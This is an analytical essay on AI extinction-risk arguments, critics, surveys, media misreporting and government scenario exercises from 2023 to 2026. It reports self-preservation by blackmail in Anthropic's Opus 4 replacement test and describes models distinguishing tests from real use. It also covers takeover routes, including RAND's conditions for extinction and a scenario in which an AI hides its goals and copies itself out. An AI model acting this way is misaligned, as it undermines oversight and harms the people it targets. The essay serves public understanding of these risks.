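Schneier was surprised by the headlines announcing that AI could lead to extinction, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had a stronger headline than most newspapers: "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The statement itself says only that both risks should be priorities, which could be true even if one were much more likely than the other. Few reports discussed how extinction would happen, though Roose remarked that researchers sometimes stop short of explaining it.

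### The objections

Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, complained that same week that the signatories had offered "no tangible scenario". His article, which Freethink republished as *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, went through the eight types of risk listed elsewhere on the Center's website. He thought all eight were bad, but he could not see how any except weapons would end the species. He argued that anyone who claims a risk of extinction has to explain how it would happen, because otherwise the public is left alarmed and with nothing to do.

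Four other AI researchers, three of them at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, described scenarios that the statement left out and argued against them. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, considers three ways in which one species has wiped out another: competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment. It argues that AI does not compete with people, because people supply its electricity and chips, and a superintelligence would presumably want to keep its suppliers alive. That would change only if machines took over everything from mining to chip-making, which would take a long time and give people many chances to step in. The paper accepts that AI could kill directly if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but says governments can refuse to hand those over. It argues that the environmental damage from AI also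 depends on what people choose to build.

This was more useful than a general dismissal because it identified a condition that both sides could watch for, a fully automated supply chain. But an AI system might use a method no species has used before, such as an engineered disease, or persuade people to act for it. Richards and colleagues did consider persuasion, and proposed to counter it with public education and software like the tools that block fraudulent emails. That seems a weak defence against a system they had assumed, for the sake of argument, to be better than people at almost any mental task. People would also have to act when they had the chance to intervene, and companies racing each other have a reason not to.

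Other critics objected to the attention the statement received. Four weeks after its release, *Nature* published an editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, made a similar case in *Scientific American* that August. They pointed to wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, and accused AI companies of using imaginary dangers to misdirect regulators. *AI going rogue* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025), a review of research on existential risk, calls for less attention to the worst possible outcomes and more to how society uses AI.

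The companies did have something to gain from the statement, though that does not make its warning false. Warning that a product may be powerful enough to end the world also advertises its power, and Altman was at the time proposing government licences, which an established company can afford more easily than a new one. Commercial interest is a weaker explanation of why the academics signed. Hinton, for example, had just left Google so that he could speak freely. Meta also sells AI and would have gained from the same publicity, but its leaders did not sign.

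Richards and colleagues gave a reason why talk of extinction might draw attention away from immediate harms (the distraction hypothesis): governments can pass only so many laws a year, and people can attend to only so many problems. Hendrycks had taken the opposite view on the day the statement came out, writing in a post quoted by CNN that societies can manage several risks at once. Researchers later ran experiments to test these predictions about the public, though not those about governments. Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job loss, so those subjects were still on the agenda in Washington after the statement.

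### Price's reply

The philosopher Huw Price answered the *Nature* editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), published in a Royal Society journal. He argued that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example was the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, while its engineers thought the real risk was closer to 1 in 100.

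For AI, Price suggested commercial aviation as a crude standard. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. The reason for such a strict standard is easier to see in expected deaths, meaning the number who would die multiplied by the probability:

8 billion × 1/10,000,000 = 800

8 billion × 1/100 = 80 million

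Someone who is 99% sure that AI will not cause extinction still accepts an expected loss of 80 million lives. A critic would have to be far surer than that to set the subject aside safely, and Price complained that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to be so sure.

The usual objection to this kind of argument is that if a tiny chance of an enormous harm always outweighs everything else, anyone can demand anything by describing a large enough disaster. Richards and colleagues compared the argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of hell makes it rational to believe in God. They added that people who really found the risk plausible would want to stop AI research altogether, and that most researchers do not. Price replied that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Krueger told the Canadian committee that he does want to stop work on superintelligence,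 by getting rid of the most advanced chips if necessary.

Price's argument is a strong one against refusing to discuss the risk, but it gives less support to the statement's call to make reducing that risk a global priority. Richards and colleagues agreed that some research on the risk should continue, and disputed only how high a priority it should be. To rank the risk against climate change or pandemics, a government needs to estimate how likely it is and have some idea of which measures would reduce it. Price accepts that the estimates must come from expert judgement. Cristianini's complaint still applies, because without a mechanism it is difficult to check that judgement or decide what to fund.

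### Why some Americans rejected the statement

In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. To find out why people disagreed, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to a new sample of 1,101 American adults, recruited through the online platform Prolific, and asked them to explain their answers. One researcher sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a second checked the sorting. An explanation could count under several themes.

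The right-hand column below is a judgement about what a concrete scenario could do, which the survey did not test.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Could a concrete scenario answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% | Mostly not |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Yes, by showing how it could |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Yes, if it shows why waiting is dangerous |
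| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% | Yes, by showing how they could lose it |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | No |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% | Yes |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | Probably not, and it could make this worse |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% (two people) | Yes |

The five reasons marked "yes" add up to 59.4%, but some people gave more than one of them. Allowing for the overlaps that Rethink Priorities reported, between 44% and 56% of those who disagreed gave at least one reason that a scenario could address, or about one in six of the whole sample. A scenario would probably have changed far fewer minds, because a reader can follow every step of a story and not believe it. Rethink Priorities also warned that the reasons people give may be rationalisations of a view they hold on other grounds.

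The most common reason these people gave was that other problems, especially climate change, were more urgent. Those younger than the median age were much more likely to answer this way (43% against 28%). This is the hardest reason for a scenario to address, because a story about AI cannot show that climate change matters less. It might, however, bring AI to mind more often. When Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and similar weapons and 37% for pandemics. In a 2023 YouGov poll that offered AI on a list of possible causes, about 17% chose it.

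Fewer than 3% of those who disagreed with the statement dismissed it as science fiction, a reaction campaigners often worry the public will have to warnings about AI. But they had read only one sentence, which described no scenario, and the figure could well be higher among people who had just read a story about an AI takeover.

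## A thought experiment and a laboratory test reported as events

On 1 June 2023, two days after the extinction statement appeared, several news outlets reported that an AI-controlled American military drone had killed its operator in a simulation. Unlike the statement, the story explained how AI might come to kill someone, in this case because the operator's orders stood in the way of the drone's goal. But there is no good evidence that the simulation took place. Two years later, journalists reported that an AI model had tried to blackmail an engineer. It had done so in a laboratory test in which the engineer was fictional.

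### The drone that "killed its operator"

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the drone story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Two of the society's editors, Robinson and Bridgewater, covered his talk near the end of their very long report, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the computer system in the *Terminator* films. They wrote that "one simulated test saw" a drone sent to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each strike.

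In Hamilton's account, the drone's control system earned points for each site it destroyed, but the operator sometimes refused permission. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," he said. After its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, the drone attacked the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the drone finds ten sites worth ten points each, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. Obeying earns 70 points, while killing the operator and destroying every site earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator cuts that to 50, so obeying scores higher. But destroying the tower carries no penalty, so the drone could do that, strike every site and still earn 100. A system trained only to raise its score could learn to do this if its training gave it the chance to try. Hamilton had described a recognised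 kind of mistake in setting an AI system's goals, but designers could avoid it by awarding points only for strikes the operator had approved.

People on Twitter began sharing extracts from the society's report, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). One tweet left out Hamilton and the conference, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), and began, "The Air Force trained an AI drone to destroy SAM sites." Vice published its story on the evening of Thursday 1 June, and it drew tens of thousands of interactions on social media within hours, according to Channel 4. Insider ran a similar story, Davis's *An AI-Powered Drone Tried to Attack Its Human Operator in a US Military Simulation*, and so did Fox News. At 8.37 pm Vice put quotation marks around "kills" in its headline and made it clearer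 that nobody had died.

The Guardian's *AI-controlled US military drone ‘kills’ its operator in simulated test* (2023) first appeared with a note that neither the society nor the Air Force had responded to requests for comment. About an hour later, the newspaper added a denial that the Air Force had given to Insider. It also changed the opening sentence, which had said the drone "killed its operator", to say that it "decided to 'kill'" the operator. The new quotation marks made it clearer that the death was imaginary. But the sentence still presented the test as fact, several paragraphs above the denial, and "decided" made the drone sound more like a person.

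Ann Stefanek, the Air Force spokesperson, had told Insider that the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" and that Hamilton had meant his comments "to be anecdotal", a confusing word because an anecdote is usually about something that happened. On 2 June the society added a notice to its report saying that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He still maintained that the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

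Most of the larger outlets corrected their stories within a day. Vice added the denial at 12.55 am on 2 June and Hamilton's correction at 7.30 am, changing its headline both times. Other outlets also replaced their headlines. The War Zone's became *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”*, PC Gamer's became *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, and Fox News' became *Air Force pushes back on claim that military AI drone sim killed operator*. The Guardian ran a separate story about the retraction. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces that story in *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI in conflict* (2023).

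Some outlets corrected the text but kept a misleading headline. *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* (Hauptman, 2023) added the denial and Hamilton's clarification. A May 2026 copy of TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise* still has that headline, although the article quotes the Air Force's denial. The claim also continued to circulate without correction. *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator* (Tuquero, 2023), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, rated it false after it appeared in an Instagram video.

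Some outlets doubted the denial. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* left open whether the simulation had taken place. The War Zone pointed out that a press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at an air base in Florida. That doubt was reasonable while the denial came only from headquarters, but Hamilton, the story's only source, then withdrew it himself. Channel 4 concluded that there was no evidence for the simulation and strong evidence against it. Full Fact could not find out who had devised the thought experiment.

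Before the retraction, The War Zone had asked the most useful questions. It asked how a drone that needed human permission to fire could have fired on the human, and why the designers deducted points for attacking their own side instead of making such attacks impossible. Anyone who had run the simulation could have answered immediately, but questions like these often have no answer in a thought experiment, because its author specifies only the details they need.

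Defense One and Tom's Hardware both mentioned that week's extinction statement at the end of their articles. For a day or so, the drone story served as the concrete example that the statement lacked. After the retraction, it became a good example for people who thought that fears of AI came from science fiction.

### The blackmail test

A system card describes a new AI model and the tests its developer ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published with the models on 22 May, describes a test in which the testers asked Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails implied that another AI system would soon replace Opus 4, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The testers also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions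 for its goals.

Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and sharing its values. PC Gamer reported that it did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Fortune (2025) explained that the testers had left the model only two real options, to accept its replacement or attempt blackmail. Anthropic found that when Opus 4 had other ways to argue for its survival, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic described the extreme behaviour as rare and difficult to elicit in the finished model, though more common than in earlier models.

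The headlines left out most of these conditions. Axios' headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), was defensible, because a test can show an ability, and the article explained that the emails were fictional. PC Gamer's headline took the phrase "84 percent of rollouts" from the card. AI researchers use "rollout" to mean a single run of a test, but most people use it to mean the launch of a product. A reader could easily conclude that the model resorts to blackmail most of the time.

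The 84% is a conditional probability, the chance of a threat *given* the planted emails, the instructions and the lack of alternatives. To estimate how often the model would blackmail people in ordinary use, one would also need to know how often such circumstances arise. Suppose they arise in one conversation in a million, and that the model then behaves exactly as it did in the test:

0.84 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00000084

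Each user would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of receiving a threat, but a billion conversations would produce about 840 threats. Only the 0.84 figure comes from the test. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and it is uncertain whether the model would behave the same way outside the test.

A month later, Anthropic published a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers in similar fictional companies. The models had harmless business goals and could send emails on their own. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported the highest rate, 96%, which Opus 4 shared with one of Google's models. The two studies used different set-ups, so the rise from 84% to 96% does not mean that Opus 4 had become more dangerous. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the models'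 goals and the company's, the models almost never blackmailed anyone.

### Is a contrived test worth anything?

Fortune called the test "highly contrived", and many readers made the same complaint. An email about an affair, next to one about an imminent shutdown, looks like the set-up of a thriller. Language models learn from a lot of fiction, so Opus 4 may have been continuing the story the way a thriller would.

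In *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, make a broader criticism of research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They compare this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", some researchers thought she had invented a name for it. Sceptics replied that she might have been naming the water and then the bird. Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming risks the same mistakes of relying on striking anecdotes, working without a clear theory, and attributing human traits to the subject too readily. They call for more rigorous experiments with proper comparison conditions.

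Some of these criticisms apply to the blackmail test more than others. A rate over many runs is better evidence than one anecdote, and the follow-up did include comparison conditions. But "blackmail" is a human crime that requires intent, and a count of threatening emails cannot establish that the model had any. *Agentic Misalignment* also reports a result that bears on whether the model was just playing along. When Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, it blackmailed the target, a fictional company executive, in about 55% of runs, against 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test. One would expect the opposite if it made threats only because it recognised a fiction. The comparison is not conclusive, because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written and did not control what it believed.

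Anthropic defends such tests as a way to find risky behaviour before it causes real harm. Car makers crash cars into walls for the same reason. The researchers acknowledged that they had deliberately limited the models' options, and said that they knew of no such behaviour in real use. But the models could always accept replacement, which harmed nobody, and a reliable assistant would have done so every time. The test is therefore good evidence that Opus 4 could produce a targeted threat without anyone asking for one, but poor evidence about how often that would happen in a real office.

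### Telling a story, a test and an incident apart

In Hamilton's story, the drone, its operator and its behaviour were all imaginary. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the company and the engineer were imaginary, but the model was a real product and wrote the threats itself. In an actual incident, the system and the people or organisations it affects are all real.

| | Story | Test | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|
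| What a reader can check | Whether each step is possible | The system, its instructions and options, the number of runs, and what happened when the testers changed the conditions | The date, the records of what the system did, and accounts from those affected |
| What it can show | How a harm might come about | That a system behaves in a certain way under certain conditions | That the harm has happened at least once |

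News reports often omit the information in the first row, and the word "simulation" is especially unclear because it can mean either a computer test or an imagined example. A reader can start by asking who ran the test and on which system. In June 2023 no article identified the system, which was a reason for caution even before the denial. A test can also become an incident, as in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face.

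### What studies of news coverage have found

One viral story is weak evidence of how the news media usually cover AI risk. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos sorted the harms described in news from 27 countries into six categories. Risks to society were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, harmful content, and effects on people's thinking. Existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental ones. The mix varied with the outlet's political leaning. The ranking is evidence against the complaint that extinction crowds other AI harms out of the news, although it does not show which stories people read or remember.

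In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 articles from widely read English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used a partly automated method to examine the roles AI played, such as tool or threat, in more than 49,000 sentences. After the release, coverage grew about tenfold and associated AI with danger more often. It also relied more on experts and political leaders, and the human qualities that journalists attributed to AI changed.

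Their sample ends just before the drone story, which came from a seniorficer and described a machine that appeared to make its own decisions. Neither study was designed to measure how often journalists report a thought experiment or a test as an event, so it is unclear whether the drone story was a rare mistake or an extreme case of a common one.

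## Scenarios written for governments, 2023 to 2026

Governments also write scenarios, usually to test their own plans. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) describes five scenarios for the world in 2030. The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers on scientific evidence, published the discussion paper a week before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. More than 50 experts contributed to the paper, in which "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at the time.

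### Five futures for 2030

The office began with 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them under five headings: how capable AI systems become, who owns and can use them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and how well countries cooperate. It gave each heading two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), a longer version dated January 2024 but not published until April 2025, describes the rest of the method. The team discarded implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13, and experts then voted for a final five that were varied and interesting, rather than the most likely.

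The longer version also scores each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) under every heading. The table below shows two of the scores. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people at most mental tasks.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Capability | Safety | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Anyone can download powerful AI agents, which cause accidents and help criminals | 5 | 1 | No mention, although terrorists are trying to develop biological weapons |
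| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies automate many jobs and the public turns against AI | 4 | 5 | In the longer version, people worry about it less than they did in the early 2020s |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems are in use, and fraud is widespread | 3 | 2 | No mention |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A company sells what appears to be AGI | 5 | 4 | Some researchers fear an uncontrolled superintelligence, and the public is becoming aware of "potential existential risks" |
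| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow and investors lose interest | 1 | 4 | No mention |

Knife Edge raises existential risk more directly than the other scenarios, yet it has a high safety score because its AI system has passed every check that developers and governments agreed on. The scenario with the lowest score doesn't mention existential risk. The worry in Knife Edge is that no set of checks can cover everything such a general system might do, and that the system may behave well because it recognises a test. Readers can dispute these specific concerns, which makes Knife Edge more useful than a bare warning. But nobody is killed in the story, which ends in 2030 with the danger unresolved.

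The Government Office for Science dealt with extinction in a separate chapter, which described three routes to disaster. People might be unable to correct or switch off a misaligned system. One company's model might run so many important systems that they all fail together. Or people might gradually hand over control to systems they don't understand and become unable to manage without them. To threaten humanity's existence, a model would need some control over something like weapons or finance, and would have to defeat people's attempts to stop it. The office concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule this out, but that many experts thought it very unlikely and saw few plausible ways for it to happen.

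The report gave no numerical estimates for any of its five futures. It stated that "Scenarios are not predictions" and that numerical forecasts often overestimate or underestimate technical progress and may leave out factors such as regulation and public acceptance. The experts consulted gave dates for the arrival of AGI that ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never. The report also left out any new action by the British government so that officials could test their own policies against each scenario. This made all five futures fairly grim by design, and anyone who read them as forecasts would have been too pessimistic.

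Without probabilities, officials can still look for measures that would help in every future, such as teaching people to use AI safely, but an expensive precaution that helps in only one is harder to justify. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution costs £1 billion and would prevent £50 billion of damage, but only in the Knife Edge future. It is worth buying if that future has more than a 2% chance of happening. Readers of the scenarios have to judge for themselves whether it does.

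Thinks, a research company, presented the five futures to 32 members of the public in workshops. Participants saw the scenario about jobs as inevitable, and some felt that Unpredictable Advanced AI was already starting to happen. They disagreed about how plausible Knife Edge was, and they may have expressed fear most openly about that scenario. Yet the Government Office for Science reported that participants worried most about crime and economic and social disruption. This is slight evidence against the distraction hypothesis, since participants still discussed jobs and fraud when they were also shown a story about losing control of AI. But the workshops were small, and the facilitators had introduced the topics of jobs and fraud too.

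### The speech and the headlines

Rishi Sunak presented the government's papers in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023. He called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and said that it would have been easier to talk only about the opportunities (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). His most alarming claim, which Computer Weekly printed with its qualification, was that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that this was not something people needed to be "losing sleep over right now", according to Newswav's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority*.

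Some outlets cut the qualification. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) replaced it with an ellipsis. HuffPost UK's *Humanity Could 'Lose Control' Of Artificial Intelligence, Warns Rishi Sunak* started the quotation just after it, at "There is even the risk", so readers could not tell anything was missing. Cooke (2023), in *Sunak issues terrifying AI warning over risk of 'EXTINCTION'* for GB News, mentioned "extreme cases", though few readers would remember that after the headline. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* kept the whole sentence.

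City AM's *No10*, which appeared before the speech, divided the office's conclusion between its headline and its text. The headline said Downing Street could not rule out an "existential threat", and the article reported that government experts thought it "highly unlikely". Both statements are accurate, but the headline tells readers very little on its own, because many unlikely things cannot be ruled out.

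Journalists were reporting alarm that Sunak himself had expressed. He called the papers a "stark warning" and repeated the one-sentence extinction statement from May. Heale (2023) wrote in the *Spectator* piece *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* that "Dr Doom" was a fitting nickname for him at certain points in the speech. None of these headlines mentioned any of the five futures, although civil servants had written a story about a system that passes its safety tests and may be hiding something. The headlines were about extinction and losing control, much as they had been in May.

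The government had tried to include sceptics. It published a longer discussion paper on AI's capabilities and risks alongside the scenarios. The paper's outside reviewers (UK government, 2023) included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, and Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised it. *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, a UK government press release about the speech, describes the paper as covering harms to society and misuse as well as loss of control.

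### From Bletchley to Paris

On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, whether deliberate or unintentional, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. It also covers bias and privacy. It does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", so a government could sign it without taking a position on whether AI might end humanity. It also does not describe how the catastrophic harm it warns of would unfold.

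In a speech in London the same day, Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence. But she argued for a broader meaning of "existential". If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, she asked, is that not existential for him? The example effectively drew attention to immediate harms, but it also blurred a useful distinction, because protecting patients from faulty software requires different government measures from protecting humanity as a whole.

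A March 2024 report by Gladstone AI, a small company that the US State Department had hired in 2022, addressed extinction much more directly. The report drew on conversations with more than 200 people in government, AI companies and elsewhere. It warned that in the worst case advanced AI could pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species", either because somebody used it as a weapon or because its developers lost control of it. In one of its examples, a person could bring down the North American power grid by typing an instruction to an AI system, which would be a catastrophe but fall far short of extinction.

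The Gladstone report recommended making it illegal to train AI models with more than a set amount of computing power. Greg Allen, an AI policy specialist at a Washington think tank, told *Time* that the government was extremely unlikely to do this, and it did not. CNN's headline correctly described the report as commissioned by the State Department, but a hurried reader could have mistaken it for the department's own opinion. The report states that it does not represent the government's views.

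By early 2025 the mood among governments had changed. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris on 11 February that he had not come to talk about AI safety but about AI opportunity, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He did not take up any particular scenario and say why it was wrong. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration. (By the autumn of 2026 American officials were using the term "super intelligence" themselves.)

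Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Supporters of the distraction hypothesis could fairly cite the shift away from work on bias. But the institute's work still covered fraud and child abuse, which are also immediate harms, and the stated reason for the change was national security, not extinction. The institute also continued to study whether people could lose control of AI systems.

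### RAND's attempt to describe extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a paper by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines whether an AI system could kill everyone if it tried, a question the Center for AI Safety had left open two years earlier. It does not address how likely an AI system is to try.

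The researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. A single convincing scenario would refute this. They then examined three possible means of extinction, which they defined as the death of every human being rather than the collapse of civilisation.

For nuclear war, they assumed that an AI system could somehow launch the world's weapons. The explosions alone might kill hundreds of millions of people. But there are too few warheads to reach everyone or contaminate all the world's farmland, and they thought the smoke would be less severe than what followed the asteroid impact that probably killed the dinosaurs. They judged that a nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction because some people would survive and could rebuild the population.

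They took engineered pathogens more seriously. Even here the arithmetic is less obvious than it looks, because a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave a good many alive:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

Humanity might be able to recover from a population of several thousand. The authors still considered an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat if an AI system could make the pathogen even deadlier and spread it worldwide. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, whose members the system would have to find and kill in some other way.

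The third means was deliberately changing the atmosphere. The authors did not expect ordinary climate change to cause extinction, even if AI sped it up, because some places would remain habitable. They found that an actor with enough industrial capacity could in principle warm the planet until nowhere habitable remained. The actor would have to hide a very large operation from international monitoring, or stop anyone from shutting it down.

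So RAND could not rule out extinction by two of the three means. It also found that each would be immensely difficult and that none could happen by accident. An AI system would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
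- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

These conditions also serve as indicators, because people can watch for each of them. Governments can record which weapons and industrial plants depend on AI. Researchers can test whether models deceive their users, as Anthropic did with its blackmail test. The fourth condition resembles the fully automated supply chain that Richards and colleagues described in 2023. Objectives are the hardest to monitor, because a system that is good at deception would also hide its objectives.

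*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the campaigning organisation Existential Risk Observatory, disputed RAND's order of events, arguing that an AI system would first take control of society and only then decide what to do with people. The system could set some people against the rest, and it would be in no hurry. This is a good answer to RAND's point about isolated survivors, who are much less of an obstacle to a system that has centuries to find them. The Observatory does not explain how the system would take control, which RAND had not set out to study either. Its argument also shows what RAND left out by considering only extinction, since a permanent loss of control is an existential risk even if nobody dies.

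Vermeer presented the RAND report himself in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, under a line saying that "a little math" shows it "wouldn't be that easy". ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* went further, with a headline saying that AI probably won't kill us all, and called extinction "highly unlikely". RAND had found that extinction would be difficult to cause, which doesn't make it unlikely. Landing on the Moon was extremely difficult, but by the summer of 1969 it was not unlikely, because a rich country was determined to do it. The likelihood of extinction depends partly on whether a capable system would ever try to cause it, a question RAND had set aside. ConsumerAffairs also listed climate change as an unlikely route to extinction, which is true of ordinary warming but leaves out RAND's finding about deliberate warming.

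The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) used the same report to alarm people. Its headline listed pathogens, geoengineering and nuclear weapons, and the article described "three simulations". RAND had analysed the scenarios on paper, so "simulation" was as misleading here as it had been in the story of the drone and its operator. The article did report that AI was currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. Both outlets could cite the report for support because RAND had examined whether AI could wipe out humanity, while readers mostly wanted to know how likely that was.

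### Official scenarios in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, is the second edition of a review that grew out of the Bletchley summit. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The first edition had called such scenarios "hypothetical". The second states that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, such as working on their own. It also reports that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. In Knife Edge, British civil servants had imagined evaluators facing that problem several years later, in around 2030.

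Four months later Britain replaced its five scenarios with new ones. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the Government Office for Science wrote with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry, uses nearly the same method, with six uncertainties instead of five. Labour displacement now has its own heading. "Safety" has been renamed "Security", but that heading still begins with whether AI systems do what their operators intend and whether people can control them. In two of the new scenarios AI progress slows, in two it continues at roughly its current pace, and in the last, Take-Off, it accelerates sharply.

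In Take-Off, the leading AI system acquires the goals of resisting human control and gaining influence while it is being trained, and its developers don't notice. The United States and China are in an arms race, so people dismiss the warning signs. A leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each repair seems to work. By 2030 the system controls critical systems. In an outlook to 2040, Take-Off adds that the AI might use cyberattacks, dangerous science or influence over powerful people to keep or extend its power, and that "in the most extreme case" this could pose an existential threat.

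Loss of control also occurs outside Take-Off. In Open Frontier, where progress has slowed, rogue systems have already evaded shutdown and accumulated resources. In the outlook for Transformation Economy, AI systems mostly behave as intended, yet people are likely to lose influence as they delegate more decisions. In one of the scenarios civil servants wrote in 2023, researchers feared loss of control, while the later set includes it as an event in two scenarios and as a gradual trend in a third.

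The system in Take-Off meets two of RAND's four conditions, because it controls critical systems and deceives people. It does not meet the third, because it wants influence and has no aim of killing anyone. Whether it meets the fourth is unclear. Robots do complex work in many industries in the scenario, but they may not be able to keep the system running without human help. Take-Off describes in some detail how people might lose control but says little about how that could lead to extinction. RAND's report examines the means of extinction closely but does not explain how an AI system would come to use them. A complete account would have to combine the two, and its weakest part would be the system's motive for killing people.

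The main findings are also blunter than in 2023. The Government Office for Science now warns that without government intervention AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms", and it no longer qualifies the warning by adding that many experts think the worst outcome highly unlikely. It still gives no probabilities. It explains that estimating how likely each scenario is was "outside the scope" of the work, because more data and calculation will not settle the matter under deep uncertainty. That is a reasonable position for a planning exercise, but it doesn't help ministers decide how much to spend in response.

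The health ministry had already adapted three of the new scenarios, including Take-Off, to look for weaknesses in its plans for hospitals and social care. Its officials assumed that AI would be highly capable and asked how the country could deploy, govern and benefit from it. Under "security", they asked whether rules could manage risk without making Britain less competitive. That was a sensible question for a health ministry, but officials could work through it without deciding whether they believed the part of the story in which a system hides its goals.

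Global Government Forum, a publication for civil servants, covered the update calmly in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Its headline gives the scenarios' purpose, which the headlines about Sunak's speech did not. The comparison is not entirely fair, because GB News and the *Independent* write for a general audience and were reporting a prime minister's remarks about extinction.

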